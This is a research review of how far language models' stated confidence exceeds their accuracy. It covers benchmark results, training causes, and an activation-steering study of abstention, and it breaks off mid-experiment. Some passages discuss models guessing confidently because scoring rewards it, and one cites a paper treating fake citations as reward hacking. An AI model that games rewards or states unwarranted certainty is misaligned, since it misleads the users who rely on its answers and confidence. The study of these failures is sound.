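Most language models are overconfident on most tests, but how overconfident they are depends heavily on the questions. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave two sets of questions to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from December 2024. On GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems, o1 was right 96.4% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was right 8.0% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 93%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points on GSM8k and 85 on Humanity's Last Exam, because accuracy was 88 points lower on the second test while confidence was only 7 points lower.

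Many of the most detailed studies used models from 2023 to early 2025, which developers have since replaced, so these studies are better evidence of what widens or narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy than of how wide it is today.

### Factual questions that need reasoning

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models, all from before 2025, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. To make questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, they combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, using logical rules such as negation and transitivity. The models answered each question and gave the probability that their answer was correct. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how often each model is right when it reports complete certainty.

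| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap (points) | Accuracy at 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 | 80% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 | 65% |

The gap is much smaller for o1 than for GPT-3.5, but only because o1 is more accurate. Their average confidence is almost the same. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin flip, so something in the questions probably led it towards wrong answers, and its usual gap may be smaller than 59 points.

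Sun and colleagues recruited people online to answer ten questions each from a subset of 2,000. They were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Their average confidence was 70%, so they were overconfident by only 4 percentage points. They gave a confidence of 50% for nearly 35% of their answers, indicating that they were guessing.

When people were completely certain, they were no more accurate than the models. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 2.6 points for each one-point drop in confidence, while people's fell by only about half a point. At a stated confidence of 90%, GPT-4o's expected accuracy is therefore about 54%, which widens the gap between its confidence and accuracy from 20 points to 36. When people gave their chances as 50%, they were right 54% of the time.

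This steep slope affects where a gate's threshold should be. A gate set at 70% confidence would almost never send GPT-4o's answers to a slow strategy, whereas one set at 95% could pick out a group of answers, nearly half of which are wrong. But it would do so imprecisely, because confidence accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o's answers are correct.

A model's overconfidence can also affect the person using it. In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own answer and confidence. Some also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, and adding the confidence brought no significant further gain. People's overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they saw both.

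The effect was worst for model answers with a confidence of 80% to 90%, where a second check would have been most useful. These answers did not improve people's accuracy but raised their overconfidence by 13 to 16 points. Someone who reads such an answer then chooses between accepting it, which is the fast strategy, and looking further, which is the slow one, after the answer has inflated their confidence.

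### Difficulty and subject

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how calibration changes with difficulty. It gave three models from the first half of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B) multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, GPT-4o answered 94.8% of the high-school biology questions correctly, with an ECE of 2.9 points. On expert chemistry it answered 35.0% correctly, with an ECE of 48.5 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence on expert chemistry was about 84%, only roughly 10 points lower than on high-school biology, even though its accuracy was 60 points lower.

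In experiments by Moore and Healy (2008), people overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. Xu and colleagues found that language models do the same, but that their confidence changes less with difficulty than people's does. The comparison is loose because the models answered different questions, as the original quizzes were not available.

The subject mattered as much as the level. GPT-4o had nearly the same accuracy and ECE on expert biology (68.6% and 20.1 points) as on high-school physics (72.0% and 20.6). The label "expert" is therefore a poor guide to where a model will be overconfident, and the model's accuracy on similar questions is a better one.

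On professional exams, a gate that relies on such confidence may catch few errors. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, a cross-sectional study of several models, GPT-4o got 71 of 237 answers wrong and gave 67 of those a confidence score of 8 or higher, which the study counts as high. A gate that sent every answer with a lower score to a slow strategy would have caught 4 of the 71 errors. Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 made about half as many errors, but they also gave high confidence to about 94% of them.

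### Estimates before and after an attempt

A gate may get a different confidence estimate before an attempt than after it. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on five tasks between November 2023 and March 2025. In three of the tasks, participants did a short practice round with feedback, predicted how many answers they would get right, completed the task, and then estimated how many they had got right. These tasks were identifying 20 quick sketches, answering 22 trivia questions on popular culture, and answering 30 questions about an unnamed university whose data were not online. Each chatbot repeated the sketch task 30 times and each question task 100 times.

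| Task | Who answered | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches (2024) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions (early 2025) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
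| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions (March 2025) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini's estimates rose after every task, even when it had recognised fewer than one sketch in twenty. In a university news article, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash says that people lowered their estimates after the attempt, while models tended "to get more overconfident". That is too broad a summary of the table, because Claude Haiku 3.5 lowered its estimates in both tasks it took, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's estimate in the trivia task moved closer to its score. People's estimates in the trivia task moved away from their scores, falling below the number of correct answers that guessing would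 produce.

Xu and colleagues found a larger difference between estimates models made after answering questions and estimates they made without answering. They asked models either to answer ten questions and estimate how many they had got right, or only to estimate how many they could get right. On expert physics, Claude 3 Sonnet's expected calibration error (ECE) was 65.0 points when it answered first and 16.7 when it only estimated. On college biology, where it was right about 90% of the time, ECE was lower when it answered first, at 7.9 points compared with 17.1. At that accuracy, overconfidence can't account for more than about 11 points, so some of the 17.1-point error must have been underconfidence.

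Confidence given in advance may therefore be the less inflated signal on hard questions, which would help a gate that has to choose a strategy before running either one. But these estimates are for whole blocks of questions, and a gate has to choose for each question separately. On the university questions, Cash and colleagues also collected a confidence rating for each answer. The chatbots' ratings barely ranked right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.58 for all four, compared with 0.52 for people.

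### Models that deliberate first

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models trained to reason before answering: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models date from December 2024 to February 2025. Instructed not to use the internet, they answered questions from five benchmarks under four prompts and stated their confidence in each answer.

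Calibration was again better where accuracy was higher. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two older multiple-choice tests, the models were right more than 90% of the time and were well calibrated. Accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower, and calibration clearly worse, on StrategyQA, which requires unstated reasoning steps, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts such as who received a particular award in 2010, every model scored below 40%, and the models often gave more than 85% confidence to wrong answers. A model whose confidence averaged 85% on SimpleQA would have a gap of more than 45 points between confidence and accuracy.

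For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the benchmarks was −1. A model that gave every answer the same high confidence would produce this result, because each point of lost accuracy would add a point of calibration error. Claude was the best calibrated of the four models overall and had a weaker correlation, −0.69. These correlations are rough because they come from only five benchmarks, but they fit the evidence from older models that did not deliberate by default.

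Mei and colleagues also varied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. Averaged over the tests, more reasoning raised accuracy and improved calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. Little changed on StrategyQA, while on SimpleQA accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more. One would expect this if reasoning can help a model work out an answer but can't supply a missing fact.

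The paper's averages don't support, as a general rule, its abstract's claim that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but the claim holds for questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. On these, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini between low and high effort and by 2 points for Claude. Because accuracy on these questions is always zero, the rise means that the models became more confident in wrong answers. A gate that checks confidence only after deliberation may therefore be less likely to trigger retrieval, the slow strategy that could have supplied the fact.

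Reviewing an answer afterwards had mixed effects on calibration. In a fresh session, a model read the earlier reasoning and gave a new confidence estimate without changing the answer. When prompted to find flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated, became more overconfident.

### Format, wording and model size

The answer format limits how far a model's confidence can exceed its accuracy. Guessing on yes-or-no questions is right about half the time, so even a model that guesses with complete certainty has a gap of about 50 points. On open-ended questions, the gap can approach 100 points. SimpleQA was both the hardest test Mei and colleagues used and the only open-ended one, so their results can't separate the effect of format from that of difficulty. SimpleQA also includes only questions that GPT-4 answered wrong at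 least once, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on questions from ordinary users.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect a model's stated confidence. When Han and colleagues asked o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of April 2025, to explain its confidence on GSM8k, its average confidence rose from 84% to 90% with almost no change in accuracy, even though it did not give the explanations. Xu and colleagues found that models expressed more confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, despite similar accuracy.

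Smaller models tend to be more overconfident. On Sun and colleagues' questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by 33 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 23 for the 8-billion one, although their accuracy was nearly the same. In the trivia task, Claude Haiku 3.5 overestimated its score, while the larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its own. On Humanity's Last Exam, o4-mini averaged 77% confidence and 18.1% accuracy, while o3 averaged 55% confidence and 20.3% accuracy. These models also differ in training, so size may not be the cause.

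The direction of the error also recurs outside question answering: Barkan and colleagues found that models overpredict their success on coding tasks.

### Good calibration and underconfidence

Some models have been well calibrated by at least one measure. Mei and colleagues cite OpenAI's result that GPT-4, before training on human feedback, had an ECE of 0.7 on part of MMLU. The number makes sense only as a percentage, since 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale would mean very poor calibration. The result comes from token probabilities rather than stated confidence, so it shows that a model's output probabilities can closely match its accuracy, but not that the model can report those probabilities in words.

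A model's stated confidence can differ from the probabilities it assigns to its answer tokens. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B answered 2,487 questions from a US medical dataset. Their stated confidence was above 80% whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but in every model these were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for correct answers than for wrong ones. When an answer was wrong, the probability was often spread over several options. A gate choosing between fast and slow strategies would therefore have had better information from the token probabilities than from the stated confidence.

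Chatbots were also well calibrated on some forecasts in the study by Cash and colleagues. ChatGPT-3.5 predicted the winners of American football games for nine weeks in 2023 and 2024. It was right 66.4% of the time and expected to be right 67.1% of the time. Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted 6.13 of nine Oscar winners correctly on average, exactly as many as it expected. But the chatbots' confidence did little to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 for ChatGPT on football and 0.58 for Gemini on the Oscars. ChatGPT's estimates hardly varied from week to week, so its good calibration may reflect a sensible guess about football games in general.

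Underconfidence appears mainly on easy questions. On GSM8k, o3 was right 96.7% of the time, but its average confidence was 84%. o4-mini was almost equally accurate, with an average confidence of 99%. A system that sent every answer with confidence below 90% to a slow strategy would waste effort on simple problems that o3 had already solved correctly.

### Current models and the trend

Developers' reports on the recent models that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked give no calibration results, but Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard publishes them for most of its entries. The exam has 2,500 questions written by academic specialists, and about a quarter are multiple choice.

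Scale Labs reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like ECE, it compares confidence with accuracy within groups of answers, but it squares the differences before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large errors count for more. It doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but on this test the error has been almost entirely overconfidence. Han and colleagues published the average confidence of four OpenAI models, and each average is within 3 points of the model's accuracy plus its calibration error.

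The same sum gives a rough estimate of newer models' confidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's figures from February 18, 2026, by model. The table combines some of them with Han and colleagues' 2025 figures. Its last column gives published averages for the 2025 rows and estimates for the 2026 rows.

| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Average confidence |
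|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 93% |
| o4-mini (high) | April 2025 | 18.1% | 57 | 77% |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4% | 67 | about 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | about 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | about 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 | about 96% |

By September 2026 the top accuracy on the leaderboard had reached 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. The next most accurate entry scored 46.5%, with an error of only 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition, scored 46.1% but has no published calibration error.

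Calibration error is shrinking as accuracy rises. Among entries with accuracy above 30%, published calibration errors range from 20 to 57 points, compared with 69 to 89 for those below 10%. Much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is 33 points lower than o1's, but its accuracy is 38 points higher, so its average confidence is probably no lower. Moonshot AI's Kimi models show the same pattern. An earlier copy of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Kimi K2 at 4.7% accuracy with an error of 82 points on the text-only questions, based on Scale's August 2025 figures. Kimi K2.5's accuracy is about 20 points higher and its error is 15 points lower, although the two models' question sets differ slightly.

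GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 seem to have improved on o1, with higher accuracy and an average confidence more than 10 points lower. But lower confidence is not necessarily more informative. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100 and recalculated the error. For o3, the random numbers gave an error of 36, hardly worse than the 34 from its own confidence, and its accuracy did not clearly rise with its confidence.

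The test probably exaggerates the gap. It included only questions that several leading models of the time got wrong or, if the question was multiple choice, answered no better than chance. The answer key also contains mistakes. The encyclopedia article cites a FutureHouse investigation, published in July 2025, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer with high confidence looks overconfident.

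The gap is much smaller for current models on easier tests. Dai and Wang found this for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still made errors at 100% confidence in their study.

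## Why models state more certainty than their accuracy warrants

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then adjust it in further stages (post-training). Much of the overconfidence seems to enter during post-training. GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards, according to OpenAI's plots, reproduced in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

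Pretraining does cause errors, even if the training text contains none. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a classifier. They take a mixture of half true and half false statements and sort it by whether the model gives each statement a probability above a cut-off. They then show that

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

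Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the mixture it sorts wrongly. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration at the cut-off. For a birthday that never appears in the training data, sorting is guesswork, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is close to one half. The false dates outnumber the true one by 364 to 1. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Nearly all of the model's statements about such birthdays will therefore be false.

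A model can give each of 365 dates a probability of 1 in 365 without being overconfident. It becomes overconfident when it writes "7 March" with no sign of doubt, instead of declining to answer or giving a low confidence.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Accuracy benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong one or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average, so it beats declining whenever $p$ is above 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, guessing earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average and is better only when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$, the same threshold as in the experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9.

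Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scheme may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose training data, algorithms and finished models. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it answers more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. A developer choosing by accuracy would prefer o4-mini, but OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so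 developers don't always choose by accuracy.

The 2026 paper also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. As a safeguard, each model answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who adopted it would fall on an accuracy leaderboard. When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

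The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, which suggests that some of their guessing responds to incentives. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when an error lost 3 or 9 points. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the prompt made guessing worthwhile only with a chance of being right above 75%. The models must therefore have either overestimated their chances or failed to act on accurate estimates.

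Critics have also asked how much of the guessing comes from the incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a rival account in which no language model can avoid false statements on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* responds that models can decline to answer when uncertain. Even if the rival account is right, a limit on accuracy doesn't explain why a model's confidence is higher than its accuracy.

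If a grader checks only the answer, "Canberra, 30% sure" and "Canberra, 100% sure" both earn 1 point. This scoring encourages a model to answer but doesn't reward it for claiming certainty, so it doesn't fully explain the confidence that models state.

### Preference training and confident wording

Training on human preferences could lead models to overstate their certainty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference.

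Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this bias in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of better and worse responses from the RewardBench benchmark and added a random confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two responses were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence one higher, whether the response was good or bad. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the models rated the worse response higher much more often than they did without scores.

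Preference training also seemed to raise stated confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Leng and colleagues compared two language models with versions of them that had gone through preference training. The original models gave a range of confidence scores, while the trained versions gave mostly high ones.

The paper's calibration results are less consistent. According to its text, ordinary preference training made calibration worse. But for Llama3-8B, a small open model, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, and for Mistral-7B, ECE changed by less than 0.015 on the first three tests listed. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA when answering without deliberation. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives the average confidence if the model is never underconfident.

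| Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 93% |
| After ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 94% |
| After preference training that included requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 99.7% |

Ordinary preference training hardly changed the model's average confidence. For the last row, the researchers asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. Average confidence then rose to nearly 100%, and AUROC fell almost to the level of guessing. This makes sense if the reward model's bias can shape confidence scores only when the training responses include them. When the researchers kept the same prompts but used a reward model that favoured high confidence only on better responses, ECE fell to 0.121 with similar accuracy, so the reward does affect stated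 confidence.

Llama3-8B was already about 93% confident and 72% accurate before preference training, so preference training can't be the whole explanation. Earlier fine-tuning on written answers may have trained the model to express high confidence, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Rewards for correctness alone

Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program can give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This creates the same incentive to guess as an accuracy benchmark, but the reward directly changes the model's parameters. A wrong answer gets 0 whether the model's confidence was 40% or 99%.

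The reward can also distort token probabilities. Suppose that a model can't tell certain questions apart, and that A is the right answer to 60% of them and B to the rest. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

This is highest when $q = 1$, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. Its token-probability confidence approaches 100%, but it is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining instead minimises the loss

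$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q = 0.6$, so confidence matches accuracy. Kalai and colleagues similarly suggest that calibration may worsen in post-training because reinforcement learning departs from the pretraining loss. Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, so its probabilities need not go all the way to 1.

The argument that models become overconfident because their training reward ignores stated confidence rests more on mathematics than on experiments. The plots of GPT-4 don't isolate this cause, because GPT-4's reinforcement learning used human feedback. A reward that ignores confidence also favours neither high nor low stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1's stated confidence averaged 93% and o3's 55%, although both are OpenAI reasoning models. If OpenAI trained them with similar rewards, something else must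 account for the difference. A reward that penalised miscalibration would at least favour accurate statements of confidence.

### Answers the model has already given

A model can also become more confident simply because it can see its earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", and asked for a final choice. The prompt also described advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was hidden. The researchers made up this adviser, which let them set its answer and accuracy.

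One study tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. After Gemma answered a question about a city, it received a second prompt in which its first answer and some advice could each be shown or hidden. The study measured Gemma's confidence from token probabilities, using temperature scaling to improve their calibration. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden but only 13.1% when it was visible. With the advice hidden, the second prompt contained no new evidence about the city. In that case, Gemma never changed a visible first answer, and its confidence in that answer was 0.21 too high, compared with 0.001 when the answer was hidden.

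Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people to favour options they have already chosen. They ruled out some simpler explanations:

- Gemma wasn't just copying the visible answer. On a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair, it changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had swapped in a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its own.
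- The bias also didn't depend on a visible answer outweighing facts stored in the model's parameters. It was about as strong when the prompt contained the latitudes of invented cities, so that all the necessary facts were visible too.
- When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

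GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. This may be one reason models can be more confident after answering than before, as Claude 3 Sonnet was on expert physics questions. A gate that asks a model to assess an answer still visible in the conversation may therefore get an inflated estimate.

Opposing advice instead made Gemma doubt its answer too much. When its first answer was hidden and the advice disagreed with it, Gemma changed that answer 85.0% of the time. Its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as the rule would.

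For example, suppose a model is 96% confident in one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.3}{0.96 \times 0.3 + 0.04 \times 0.7} \approx 0.91.$$

When Gemma's initial confidence in its answer was 77% and the adviser was right only 50% of the time, Gemma should clearly have kept its answer, but it switched about half the time.

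When Gemma was shown its first answer and the advice opposed that answer, the two errors partly cancelled, and its confidence was only 0.086 too high. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. But deference alone would also make a model give too much weight to advice that agrees with its answer, and Gemma barely did so.

Choice-supportive bias can't explain overconfidence in a first answer. Gemma's token probabilities were already too extreme before the second prompt. Correcting them required a temperature of 3.3, which reduces a confidence of 98% on a two-option question to about 76%.

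### Confidence that outlasts competence

Models can also stay confident after losing some of the ability that made them accurate. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) examined this by using smaller models, degrading part of a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short, and storing its parameters at lower numerical precision. It also tested models that answered from supplied evidence.

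The study found that models with comparable accuracy often differed greatly in calibration, so confidence does not simply follow ability. It also found narrow ranges of impairment in which confidence stayed high despite a substantial loss of ability. Partial or outdated memory caused much stronger overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence.

A model may become overconfident when it keeps a general association but loses the fact that made it useful. For example, a model that remembers the link between Australia and its largest city, but has lost "Canberra", can produce "Sydney" without any competing answer. A model with no relevant memory has less reason to favour any one city. Facts that appear only once in the training data may also lead to overconfidence in this way, if the model learns them only partly.

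The study used deliberately impaired models, so it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in ordinary models comes from partial memory. The mechanism also doesn't explain confident answers to questions a model has learned nothing about. But outdated memory is common in practice because facts change after training, and a model may then be most confident in its stored answer when retrieval would help most.

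### The internal signal and its expression

A model's activations can contain information about whether its answer is likely to be right even when its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, according to earlier work cited by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) also infers an internal signal from token probabilities, but finds that the metacognitive abilities based on it are limited and depend on context. It reports differences between similarly capable models, which suggest that post-training plays a part.

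Preference training probably acts mainly on how the model expresses this signal, since the reward model receives only the text of a response. When Leng and colleagues included requests for confidence in training, Llama3-8B's stated confidence rose to nearly 100% while its accuracy hardly changed. They didn't check whether an internal signal survived. Accuracy scoring mainly affects whether a model answers, and a model could learn never to decline while retaining an accurate signal.

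Correctness-only rewards can make token probabilities too extreme without removing all the information in them. In the study of medical questions, the token probabilities of fully trained models still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did. Choice-supportive bias changed Gemma's token probabilities as well as its final choices, so it affects more than wording.

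Partial memory may corrupt a model's internal confidence signal. If a model strongly associates Australia's capital with "Sydney" and has no trace of "Canberra", its activations may contain no sign of doubt to report. Training it to state its confidence better wouldn't help in that case, and the correction would have to come from outside the model, for example through retrieval. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* offers the more hopeful hypothesis that models in general already have a weak ability to assess their answers, and that later training connects this ability to their confidence reports. According to *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, it is still unclear whether confidence-related behaviour depends on a general internal signal or on shortcuts specific to each task. If it depends on shortcuts,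 training a model to report uncertainty on one kind of question may not help with another.

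## Whether models act on their own confidence

A language model's confidence can improve its choice of strategy only if it affects that choice. To test this, researchers measure the model's confidence when it has to answer, then give it an alternative, such as declining or asking for help. If the earlier confidence predicts when the model takes the alternative, the model may be acting on its confidence. But the topic or length of a question could influence both the confidence and the choice, so researchers can run a stronger test by changing the confidence itself and checking whether the choice changes too.

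*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study, did both in four phases. It used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options each. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were the right name, two wrong names and "Golden Gate".

### Abstaining as if by a threshold

In phase 1, models had to answer with a single digit, without deliberation. The researchers read confidence from the token probabilities and corrected it with temperature scaling fitted on 1,000 other questions. GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time.

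Phase 2 added a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence from phase 1 predicted when it abstained far better than the difficulty of the question, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the question's topic and wording. A confidence 10 points higher made abstention about 12 points less likely.

The researchers described this behaviour with a curve of the form

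$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(C - T)/\tau}}.$$

Here $C$ is confidence, $T$ is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, $T$ was about 0.77 and $\tau$ about 0.20. With these values, GPT-4o would abstain 27% of the time even at a confidence of 0.97, so the threshold describes a tendency, not a strict rule. The value of $T$ is uncertain, because 0.77 comes from a fit that accounts for question difficulty, while the published coefficients for confidence alone give a $T$ of about 0.56.

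The 77% threshold applies to corrected confidence. GPT-4o's raw token probabilities were so extreme that a corrected confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw one above 99%. A gate that applied the 77% threshold to raw probabilities would therefore accept many answers where GPT-4o would have abstained if given the option.

The prompt probably made the models more cautious. It included the statements that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It set no penalty for a wrong answer, so there is no correct threshold to compare with 77%. Under the decision rule, 77% would be right if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 points and a right one earned 1. The researchers also excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time, so the results describe only models that abstained more often.

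### Changing the confidence itself

In Phase 3, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations while it processes a prompt. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

The researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained. They chose 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They averaged the activations in each group just before the answer, then subtracted the weak-preference average from the strong-preference average. The result, called a steering vector, is a direction in the network's activations from low confidence to high. They then gave Gemma 500 new questions and added the vector to its activations to raise confidence, or subtracted it to lower confidence.

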